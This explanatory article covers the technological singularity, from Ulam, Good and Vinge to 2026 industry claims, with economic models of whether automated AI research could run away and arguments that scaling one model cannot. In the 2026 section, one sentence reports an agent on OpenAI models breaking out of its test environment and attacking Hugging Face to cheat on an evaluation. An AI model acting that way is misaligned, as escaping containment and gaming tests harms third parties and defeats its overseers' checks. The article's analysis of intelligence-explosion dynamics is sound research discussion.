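# The technological singularity, and whether scaling a single AI model could bring it about

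## What the singularity means and what is in dispute

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological growth drives its own acceleration and becomes too fast for people to follow. In most versions, artificial intelligence (AI) is the main cause, because once machines can design better machines, each generation could speed up the arrival of the next. The idea has been in print since 1958, but for most of that time it interested mainly science-fiction writers and a small circle of futurists. In 2026 the heads of some of the largest AI companies began using the word to describe the present. Researchers disagree about whether a singularity will ever happen and what could cause it. A narrower dispute is whether making a single model bigger, the method behind much of AI's recent progress, could ever be enough.

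### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word entered print in a memorial article for the mathematician John von Neumann, who had died the year before. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. The recollection takes up one sentence of a long article, paraphrases von Neumann rather than quoting him, and does not mention thinking machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function has no limit, finite or infinite. Ulam does not say whether the two men meant the phrase technically. If they did, they had in mind a breakdown of pattern more than a curve shooting upwards.

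The statistician I. J. Good introduced machines to the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. That prediction was wrong, but Good's guess that the first such machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" still looks plausible. Good did not guess at the principles of later machines, since machines would design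 them.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected Good's machine with von Neumann's term "singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought greater-than-human intelligence would cause the singularity and was its essence. Without such intelligence, faster technology would bring only a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed. He listed four ways it might come about: computers might "wake up", large networks and their users might "wake up" together, people might merge so closely with their computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

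Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His forecast relied on the steady improvement of computer hardware. If it failed, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. The world would then have very powerful machines but no runaway, and progress would eventually stop.

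The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In its first chapter, *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period of technical change so fast and far-reaching that it permanently alters human life. Kurzweil reached this forecast by extending a trend, rather than anticipating an event as Vinge had. He claimed that the rate of technical change doubles every decade. By that arithmetic, the whole twentieth century amounted to about 20 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, and the twenty-first would bring about 20,000. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Kurzweil's book predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045.

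### Four claims under one word

These writers did not all predict the same thing. In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that the usual definitions of the singularity do not reinforce one another and partly conflict. People use the term for at least four separate claims, and an argument for one may not support the others.

Vinge claims that there is a horizon beyond which prediction fails, because people cannot foresee what minds much cleverer than their own will do once such minds are in charge. He noticed that science-fiction writers had met this problem early, as "an opaque wall across the future". The claim does not depend on speed, because a superhuman mind that arrived slowly would be just as hard to predict. It is also hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's book, which gives dates for events after the singularity and describes life then in some detail.

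Good's claim is about an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine ability caused by machines designing better machines. It doesn't specify how far ability would rise. If machines improved their successors enormously over two years and then ran out of improvements to find, that would still count as an intelligence explosion.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a stricter idea: AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds human researchers or computing power. AI companies have been adding huge amounts of both every year, so any speedup during that time may be due entirely to the extra spending. To show that AI is driving its own acceleration, one has to ask what would happen if researchers and computing power were held constant, and nobody has run that experiment on the whole industry.

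The last claim is mathematical: some quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Ordinary exponential growth never does this. If a quantity $y$ grows at a rate proportional to its size, $dy/dt = ky$, it doubles at regular intervals for ever and is finite on every date one cares to name. If growth is proportional to the square of its size, $dy/dt = ky^2$, the solution is

$$y = \frac{1}{k(t_s - t)}$$

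and $y$ goes to infinity as the time $t$ approaches the date $t_s$. The doublings come faster and faster. Suppose the first takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half: infinitely many of them fit into twenty years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and it is the same shape as the curve $y = 1/x$ with which Kurzweil explains where the word comes from.

Hardly anyone expects such an infinity to occur in the real world. Kurzweil writes that growth rates will "remain finite, although extraordinarily large", and that history will appear to break only to people whose minds have not been enhanced. The half-joking essay *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* fits hyperbolas to several AI-related data series, including the number of research papers about emergence (abilities that appear unexpectedly in AI models), and gets a Tuesday in 2034. It treats this date as the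 point by which the trend must have either changed into something new or levelled off. One of the series has only two data points, which a hyperbola with two free parameters fits perfectly whatever their values. An infinity in a model is therefore mostly a sign that the model will stop holding, though growth that followed such a law even for a while would be remarkable.

### What company leaders meant in 2026

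People used the word much more loosely once they began applying it to their own time. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, closed a product event by telling the audience that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". When Albergotti (2026) asked him about the remark afterwards, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, Hassabis said the term "means the era that we're in". A month later, in a conversation that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) wrote up, he added that people would recognise the foothills only when they looked back in ten years' time. The metaphor implies that the main event is still to come.

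Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further in July, saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk, who had argued this since January, agreed. Days before Altman's remark, an agent (a program that pursues a task over many steps) running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, did not think this amounted to a singularity. The models were pursuing a task that people had set them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

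In the June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman argued that the singularity would come gradually, with each new ability soon seeming routine. The essay announced that "takeoff" had begun. AI researchers use that word for the moment when AI starts to improve itself (Fortune, 2025), but Altman did not yet mean fully automated self-improvement.

No one had reached that by August 2026 either. People at the AI companies still selected the research goals, validated the results and ran the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Part of the confusion comes from a second loosely defined term, recursive self-improvement. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) found that some companies apply it to any help AI gives in improving AI, while others apply it only to a fully autonomous process. In the broader sense,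 it has been happening for years, since programmers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Recursive self-improvement is best treated as a matter of degree. By September, Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision, which is much more than slight help but still far from full automation.

Several critics answered Altman directly. Riemer and Peter (2026) rejected his claim in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. As The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* summarizes their argument, they deny that people and machines are advancing along a single scale of intelligence, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Another commentator quoted there saw "no evidence that machines have entered a runaway cycle beyond human control".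 That seems a fair reading of the public record in the summer of 2026, at least for the stricter senses of "singularity". The statements show that people with an unusually close view, and a great deal of money at stake, believe something large has started, but not that AI progress would keep speeding up by itself.

### Training, scaling and elasticities

How developers make a model bears on whether a bigger one could set off a runaway. The models behind products such as ChatGPT are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first run enormous amounts of text through the model. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next and changes each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of words, the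 model predicts text well, which takes a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning. Developers then give the model tasks they can score, such as programming problems, and adjust the numbers to make successful attempts more likely.

When training ends, the developers normally freeze the model's parameters and release the model. Using it does not change the parameters, so a model that answers a million questions about AI research is no better at AI research afterwards. Making a better model takes more training, which somebody has to design, pay for and run.

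Scaling means raising a model's ability by training it with more computing power and data, and usually making it larger, while the methods stay the same. Companies can also raise ability by finding better methods. Researchers measure this progress as algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a model needs less computing power in training to reach a given level of ability. If efficiency doubles, a company can match last year's model with half the computing power, or use the same amount as before to train a stronger one. In practice companies scale and improve their methods at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

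Arguments about runaways also rely on the economic concept of elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5. If that held over a wide range, a laboratory would need four times the staff to double its output. In a feedback loop, elasticities determine whether an initial improvement dies away. If a 1% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further 0.8% improvement, which then produces another of 0.64%, and so on, the improvements shrink toward zero and total 5%. If each improvement is instead 1.2 times the previous one, they keep growing. Much of the quantitative dispute about the singularity is over which of these cases AI research resembles, and the two can look alike for the first few rounds.

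### Two loops

Such feedback might arise in two places. In the research loop, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. This loop runs in software. It produces ideas, code and trained models, and a company can copy a new model onto thousands of machines as soon as it exists. In the production loop, AI and robots help to make the chips, power plants, robots and factories that allow more AI and more robots. Each turn of this loop involves mining, building and shipping.

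Good described a research loop, or something close to it. Vinge's account relies on both the research loop and the production loop, because hardware had to keep improving before any machine could become superhumanly intelligent. The loops also reinforce each other, since chips from the production loop let researchers run more experiments, and better designs from the research loop get more out of each chip. A research loop might in principle accelerate while factory output stayed flat, and it would then change software long before it changed the supply of houses or steel.

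### Three readings of a common objection

People who doubt that the present path leads to a singularity often say that nobody can reach it by scaling a single model. This objection can mean at least three things. Any one of them could be true while the others are false, so each has to be judged on its own evidence.

The objection may mean that enlarging a model is not itself a self-improvement loop, because investors and engineers supply the extra chips and data, and growth stops when they do. In that sense it is nearly true by definition. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) also separates scaling from self-improvement. It lists four pathways from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across the board) to superintelligence: scaling models and data, shifts to new technological paradigms, better coordination among agents, and recursive self-improvement.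 But scaling would start a loop if it produced a model that could do the work of AI researchers. Researchers would need to test whether AI's contribution to its own development is large enough, and grows fast enough, to replace outside investment and engineering.

Another point in dispute is whether a single model would bring about the singularity. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. They point to the history of life, where major transitions such as the rise of multicellular organisms were social. Vinge also allowed for this possibility when he wrote of networks that wake up. It is hard, however, to decide what counts as a single model. A thousand copies of the same model, each working on a different part of a problem, are one model to the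 developers who trained it but a group to anyone watching them work. Evidence that societies of agents matter would have to show that organising them achieves something that a larger or better-trained model could not achieve alone.

Another possible objection is that software depends on the physical world. Hassabis told Albergotti that "an AGI is going to have to understand the physical world", and expects models trained on video to help with that. But claims about drugs or materials also have to be tested in experiments, which can't be rushed, and even AI research uses chips and electricity that somebody must first produce. Whether this rules out a runaway or only slows it depends on how often research has to wait for these physical steps and how long each wait lasts.

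## The case for a runaway loop in AI research

Good's 1965 argument is still the core of the case that AI research could run away. It takes up only a few lines of the original paper and has five steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities at which it would far surpass everyone.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
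4. Its successor could do the same, and so could every machine after that.
5. An intelligence explosion would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

People designed the machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to improve on its own design unless they hit on the best possible one at the first attempt. Good never said explicitly that the process would repeat, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats repetition as implicit in the idea of an explosion.

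### The missing premise about returns

But machines that design better machines need not produce an explosion. The gains might shrink so fast that ability never passes some limit, even though every machine is better than its designer. Or each machine might be 10% better than the last but take twice as long to design. Ability would then rise without limit, but more and more slowly.

Good's argument for an explosion must also assume that each gain in design ability leads to another that is large enough, and comes soon enough, for progress to speed up. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that it may not follow if ideas become harder to find or a shortage of some input holds the loop back.

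The philosopher David Chalmers set out a more careful version in 2010. He argued that human-level AI would lead to AI above the human level, and then to AI far above it, unless disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention interrupted the sequence. Most of the difficulty is in the last step. In a 2012 reply to critics, which Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Chalmers called the key issue the "proportionality thesis", the claim that within a certain class of systems, any increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If each generation can make the next one 10% more intelligent, the twentieth successor is almost seven times as intelligent as the original.

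This only partly fills the gap in Good's argument, because it rules out gains that shrink to nothing but not gains that take longer and longer to arrive. It also requires a scale on which "10% more intelligent" means something, and there is no agreed scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in Elo, the standard rating system, but exponential when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is logarithmic in those odds.

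Yudkowsky framed the question in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further an AI gets by putting its gains back into improving itself. To show why the size of the return matters, he described the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called *k*. As the team drew out a control rod in stages, the neutron count rose a little each time and levelled off. Then *k* reached 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down.

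That growth was slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. So *k* determines whether there is a runaway, but its speed also depends on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky did not claim that AI would behave like uranium, and pointed out that Fermi understood neutrons far better than anyone understands how to improve a mind.

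He then described three positions on the returns. If *k* is below one, the result is a "fizzle". Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for each further improvement in performance, so a million artificial von Neumanns might achieve little more than one. If *k* is slightly above one, AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Growth gets faster, but no single AI matters much. The explosive position relies on evidence from human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have become drastically harder to produce. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, as an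 AI could.

All of this evidence is indirect. The fossil record is evidence of how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, but better brains do not make natural selection more effective. The exponential growth in required resources applies to particular methods, and much of computer science consists of finding methods that need fewer resources. Yudkowsky himself called the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". He proposed that each side write down a curve for the returns it expected, so that evidence could count against that curve. Researchers who model the loop now mostly use a curve borrowed from economics.

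### A model of the loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the idea behind the model with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI can run on half the computing power, so the same machines can run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples each time, while the number of researchers only doubles.

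If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice the work of the last, and slows down if it takes more.

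The full model starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is a constant for how productive researchers are. The exponent $\lambda$ captures the loss from duplicated work. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, while at 0.6 it raises it by only 52%. The exponent $\beta$ captures the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If $\beta$ is 0, a constant workforce can keep efficiency growing at a constant percentage rate. At 0.4, that rate falls by 24% every time efficiency doubles.

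While people do the research, $L$ depends on how many of them companies hire, and a field with a constant workforce slows down. Once AI does all of it, the amount of research labour is the number of AI researchers that the available computers can run. That depends on the computing power $C$ and on how efficiently the AI uses it:

$$L = C \times A$$

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

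and dividing both sides by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. If $\beta$ is larger, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant and efficiency grows exponentially.

Computing power appears in the last equation only as a constant multiplier. Doubling it once makes every later doubling of efficiency quicker by the same proportion, but does not affect whether each doubling is quicker than the one before. So in this model, a bigger stock of chips can speed up either a fading loop or a runaway one, but cannot turn a fading loop into a runaway one.

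Small differences in the exponents have large effects. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are 0.6 and 0.4, or the other way round.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 21 months |
| Time for ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain | 35 months | 10 years |
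| Time for infinitely many doublings | 46 months | never |
| λ/β | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 + λ − β | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The table includes the last two rows because researchers use the letter *r* for both quantities. Forethought uses it for the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which in this model is λ/β. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both quantities are above one in the same cases, so the threshold is the same, but other values of *r* can't be compared directly between the two papers.

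The ratio λ/β also doesn't determine the speed by itself. If researchers never duplicated each other's work (λ = 1) and β were 0.67, the ratio would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take 0.79 times as long as the last, and the infinity would come after 29 months instead of 46.

That infinity comes partly from the choice of a power law, because every power law with a rising growth rate reaches infinity at a finite date. If $dA/dt$ is instead proportional to $A \log A$, the growth rate still rises forever, but efficiency is finite on every date. The model also leaves out generation time, which might never shrink to zero. The condition for acceleration is the useful part of the model, and it can hold for a time without efficiency ever becoming infinite.

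### More efficient or more intelligent?

In this model, AI gets cheaper to run, so more copies can run, but no individual AI researcher gets smarter. Good was writing about machines of growing intelligence, so a critic can fairly object that the model describes something else. Ord agrees that it is really an "efficiency explosion". A billion copies of a mediocre researcher might never have an idea that one outstanding researcher would have had.

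He answers that the model gives something like a lower bound. AI researchers that can raise efficiency can also work on raising intelligence, and would presumably do whichever helped more. If efficiency gains alone are enough for a runaway, being able to raise intelligence as well can only add to it.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) address the objection more directly in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They consider two kinds of progress. In the first, AI needs less computing power to run, so the number of researchers grows in proportion to efficiency, as in the equation above. In the second, AI needs less computing power to train, and the developer uses the freed computing power to train a more capable model on the same chips. If the work a model can do rises in proportion to this gain, research labour is again proportional to $A$, and the same equation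 follows.

The second "if" is a big assumption, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. It could be wrong in either direction. A model trained with twice the effective computing power might be only slightly better at research, or it might make discoveries that no number of weaker models could make, in which case capability gains would add more research labour than the equation allows for.

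The loop is therefore still possible, but the objection limits what the model can establish. If AI research needs better ideas and extra copies do not produce them, λ is low, and the loop may fade. Even if efficiency did explode, AI could end up far ahead of people in programming and still behind them in other work. Ord points out that much recent progress comes from training on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and that unlimited computing power might not help much where no such check exists.

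The number of AI researchers depends on how much computing power it takes to run a model, but the existing estimates of *r* for AI are based on how much it takes to train one. Nobody knows how similar the returns are for running and training.

### What the returns might be

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the work, since *r* applies to human research too. They need to know how fast a field's algorithms have improved and how fast its research effort has grown. If the algorithms' efficiency doubles more than once each time cumulative research effort doubles, *r* is above one.

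Forethought gives most weight to computer vision. The research group Epoch AI compared the fall in the computing power needed to train image-recognition models with the growth in the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a wide 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. In less closely related fields, its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of data that trial-and-error learning needs and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

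For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson made a cruder calculation. The median class of algorithms they considered became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That gives an *r* of about 4, which they tell readers to treat with particular skepticism.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted these numbers by judgement. Estimates based on training leave out later improvements, such as further training on particular tasks and better software around the model, which multiply the gains from training. They thought including these might as much as double *r*, and that new capabilities, which efficiency figures miss, might plausibly double it again. Their best guess for *r* was roughly 1 to 4.

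However, all the historical data come from years in which researchers also had growing computing power for experiments, which they would not have in a runaway driven by software alone. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2.

The threshold falls in the middle of that range. The adjustments, up and down, rest on informed opinion and are as large as the differences the measurements were supposed to settle. The estimates do show that there is little support for the strong claim that growing difficulty must stop the loop, but they don't show that the loop would run away.

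Newer calibrations are no more decisive. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, while Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop is still too weak to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

Whatever *r* is today, it has to fall eventually, because there must be a best possible use of a fixed number of chips. Forethought replies that there is no reason to expect that limit to be just above the first AI that can do all of AI research. Humans were the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and it would be a strange coincidence if they were also close to the maximum possible intelligence. This is a good argument against a limit at the human level, but a much weaker one for *r* staying above one on the way up, since improvements could become much harder to find long before they became impossible.

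### How big and how fast

The loop would probably start with a jump in the number of AI copies running. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a company that has just trained a model has enough chips to run a great many copies.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate enough text each day to match the work of about 20 million AI researchers, or somewhere between 2 million and 200 million with a generous allowance for error. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they count as one researcher's working day.

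This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need about as much computing power to run as today's models. It might need much more at first. Forethought notes that if an AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. The computing power needed would then fall as efficiency improved, so the jump would come later and more gradually.

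Eth and Davidson put the doubling time of AI software efficiency in 2025 at about six months and guess that full automation might cut it to a month or two. The pace after that depends on *r*. If the first doubling takes one month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. The first five take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which makes AI software about 30 times better in just under a year. They very roughly compare this with the current yearly rate of progress from software, chips and spending combined. So even a loop that slows down could bring a year of very fast progress without new chips, when AI could already do all of AI research. If *r* is 3, the four doublings after the first take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

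These figures leave out the loss from duplicated work, which amounts to setting λ at 1. With a lower λ and the same *r*, each doubling would be closer in length to the one before, so a runaway loop would speed up, and a fading loop would slow down, more gradually. The initial jump would be smaller in both cases, because millions of extra researchers would add less if some of their work were duplicated.

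In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how much AI progress would accelerate once AI research is fully automated. They combined uncertain estimates of the initial jump, the returns to research and the distance to the limits of software. For the returns, they used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. They found about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

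The odds depend heavily on how much room software has left to improve. The model's range for this is based on interviews about how far efficiency could exceed that of the human brain, and other people then reviewed the guesses. One author later agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty was much wider than this range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A runaway might also stop well short of any final limit. Ord lists several lower ceilings, including a lack of training data for some skills and the limits of neural networks as a way of building AI.

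The best-known attempt to imagine such a loop in detail is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which uses each of its models to help develop the next. AI assistance makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026, three times as fast in January 2027 and about 50 times as fast that September. By that autumn, hundreds of thousands of copies of its AI are working at many times human speed, but the speedup is limited because they have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. By the end of 2027, the company has AI far beyond human ability.

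The authors calculated their dates by estimating how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next, then dividing by the speedup they expected from AI at each stage. The scenario therefore illustrates what would follow from strong returns, but it isn't independent evidence for them. Its dates were also at the early end of what the authors believed. Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out. At the end of 2025, the group pushed back its forecast for fully automated programming by a few years, mainly because it expected less help from AI before that point. In the spring of 2026, it moved the forecast to an earlier date after models had improved faster than it had assumed.

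## The case that no single scaled model will get there

A company that keeps its methods fixed and trains ever larger models gets steady progress, at a pace that is fairly easy to calculate. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. According to the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute (the number of calculations that go into training a model) grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.72:

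$$\text{gain in score} \approx 6.5 \times \ln\frac{T_2}{T_1}$$

Here $T_1$ is the old model's training compute and $T_2$ is the new model's. A tenfold increase adds about 15 points. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and a 4.5-fold increase adds about 10 points. Each year, the company needs another 4.5-fold increase to gain another 10 points. After a decade, its best model has gained about 100 points and takes more than three million times as much compute to train.

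That is fast progress, but it does not speed up. To gain 10 points one year, 12 the next and 14 the year after, the company would have to multiply its training compute by 4.7, then by 6.3, then by 8.6, and a bigger model does not supply the extra chips. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the gain would fall to 6 points a year, and if investors stopped paying for more compute, the gain would fall to zero.

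The result could depend on the scale, since nobody knows whether a point at the top of the index represents as much capability as a point at the bottom. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as *e* raised to the power of the score, which turns steady growth into exponential growth. The yearly percentage gain is still constant, though, so this is not acceleration by their definition either. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether abilities would grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between if computing power and efficiency kept growing exponentially. It presents recursive self-improvement as the possible source of faster than exponential growth.

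The arithmetic supports the narrowest version of the objection, that making a model bigger is not a feedback loop. It does not settle whether a model that scores high enough could speed up research enough to start one.

### Progress that scaling does not explain

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) pointed out in *The Epoch Brief* that this was above the earlier trend for reasoning models (models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer). Steady growth in training compute would not put a model above its trend, so either compute grew unusually fast or the methods improved.

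Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outside estimates of training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan still thought computing power was perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

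Some of Kaplan's evidence comes from comparing two stages of training. In the first, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Loss does not capture anything the model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score. The figures for four OpenAI models, reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much this measure can leave out. The scores are on AECI, the capability index in Kaplan's comparison.

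| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was by far the best of the four at predicting text, and it beat GPT-4o by 10 AECI points. But o1 beat GPT-4o by more than 15 points, even though the two had nearly the same loss. If AECI points are about equal to Epoch's, one would expect a gain that size from ten times the training compute. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

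Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, show something similar. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that reasoning models' scores on Epoch's index would have risen about half as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) even if the models they were built on had never got better at predicting text. Ivanov was unsure whether this would hold for the leading companies' closed models.

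These comparisons show the limits of scaling up pretraining. They don't show that better ideas account for all the remaining gains, because reinforcement learning and letting a model think for longer also take computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note that the companies have published little about how the gains from reinforcement learning depend on compute, so outsiders can't repeat the 6.5-point calculation for that stage.

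Scaling and better methods are also hard to separate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If so, some inventions deliver their full benefit only in large models, and progress in methods might slow if companies stopped scaling. Still, if methods have contributed most of the recent gains, the objection that scaling cannot run away applies to only part of what the companies do, because the rest is research, which AI would take over in a runaway.

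### One skill at a time

Reinforcement learning has its own weakness, which is that somebody has to supply the tasks. Developers build training environments, which are simulated workplaces or problems with a way of scoring the result. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes how this works at Mechanize, a company that builds them. An engineer finds something a leading model can't do and spends about a week making an environment that teaches it. Larger models used to arrive with many new abilities at once, but Reed argues that developers now have to work for each one.

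This would explain why AI models are so uneven. Reed describes a model that can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but is nowhere near able to practise law and loses at tic-tac-toe. If abilities come from practice at particular tasks, then automating AI research would not by itself make models good at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues include this possibility in one of their models, where narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, feed back into AI research, but the broad capabilities that matter to the economy do not. AI research could then speed up without economic growth speeding up too.

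Reed admits that reinforcement learning may carry over to new tasks better than Mechanize's description implies, but he would expect AI companies to have demonstrated this by now if it did. The lack of a demonstration is weak evidence, since companies keep many of their results secret. Benchmark scores can't settle the question either, because developers can train models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Reed cites a finding that maintainers of real software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark.

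AI may be able to automate the slow, manual part of this process, since building an environment is mostly programming, which AI is good at. If an agent could do the engineer's week of work in an hour, adding skills one at a time would no longer be slow, at least for skills that a computer can score. Reed replies that automated researchers could not tell whether a model was improving at something they did not understand themselves. His argument is therefore mainly about where the scores come from, and it would apply just as much to a million small models as to one large one.

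### A society rather than a mind

The best-known argument against a single model is about what intelligence is. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) say the usual picture of the singularity, in which one titanic mind bootstraps itself to godlike intelligence, is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They argue that intelligence has many dimensions and arises from relations between different points of view, so it is not a single quantity that a machine could have more or less of than a person. Even "human-level" is unclear, because much of what people can do depends on other people.

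They support this with a history of earlier "intelligence explosions", each of which they attribute to a new kind of social unit:

- Among primates, intelligence grew with the size of the group rather than the difficulty of the habitat.
- Language let people pass on knowledge, so that no generation had to work everything out again.
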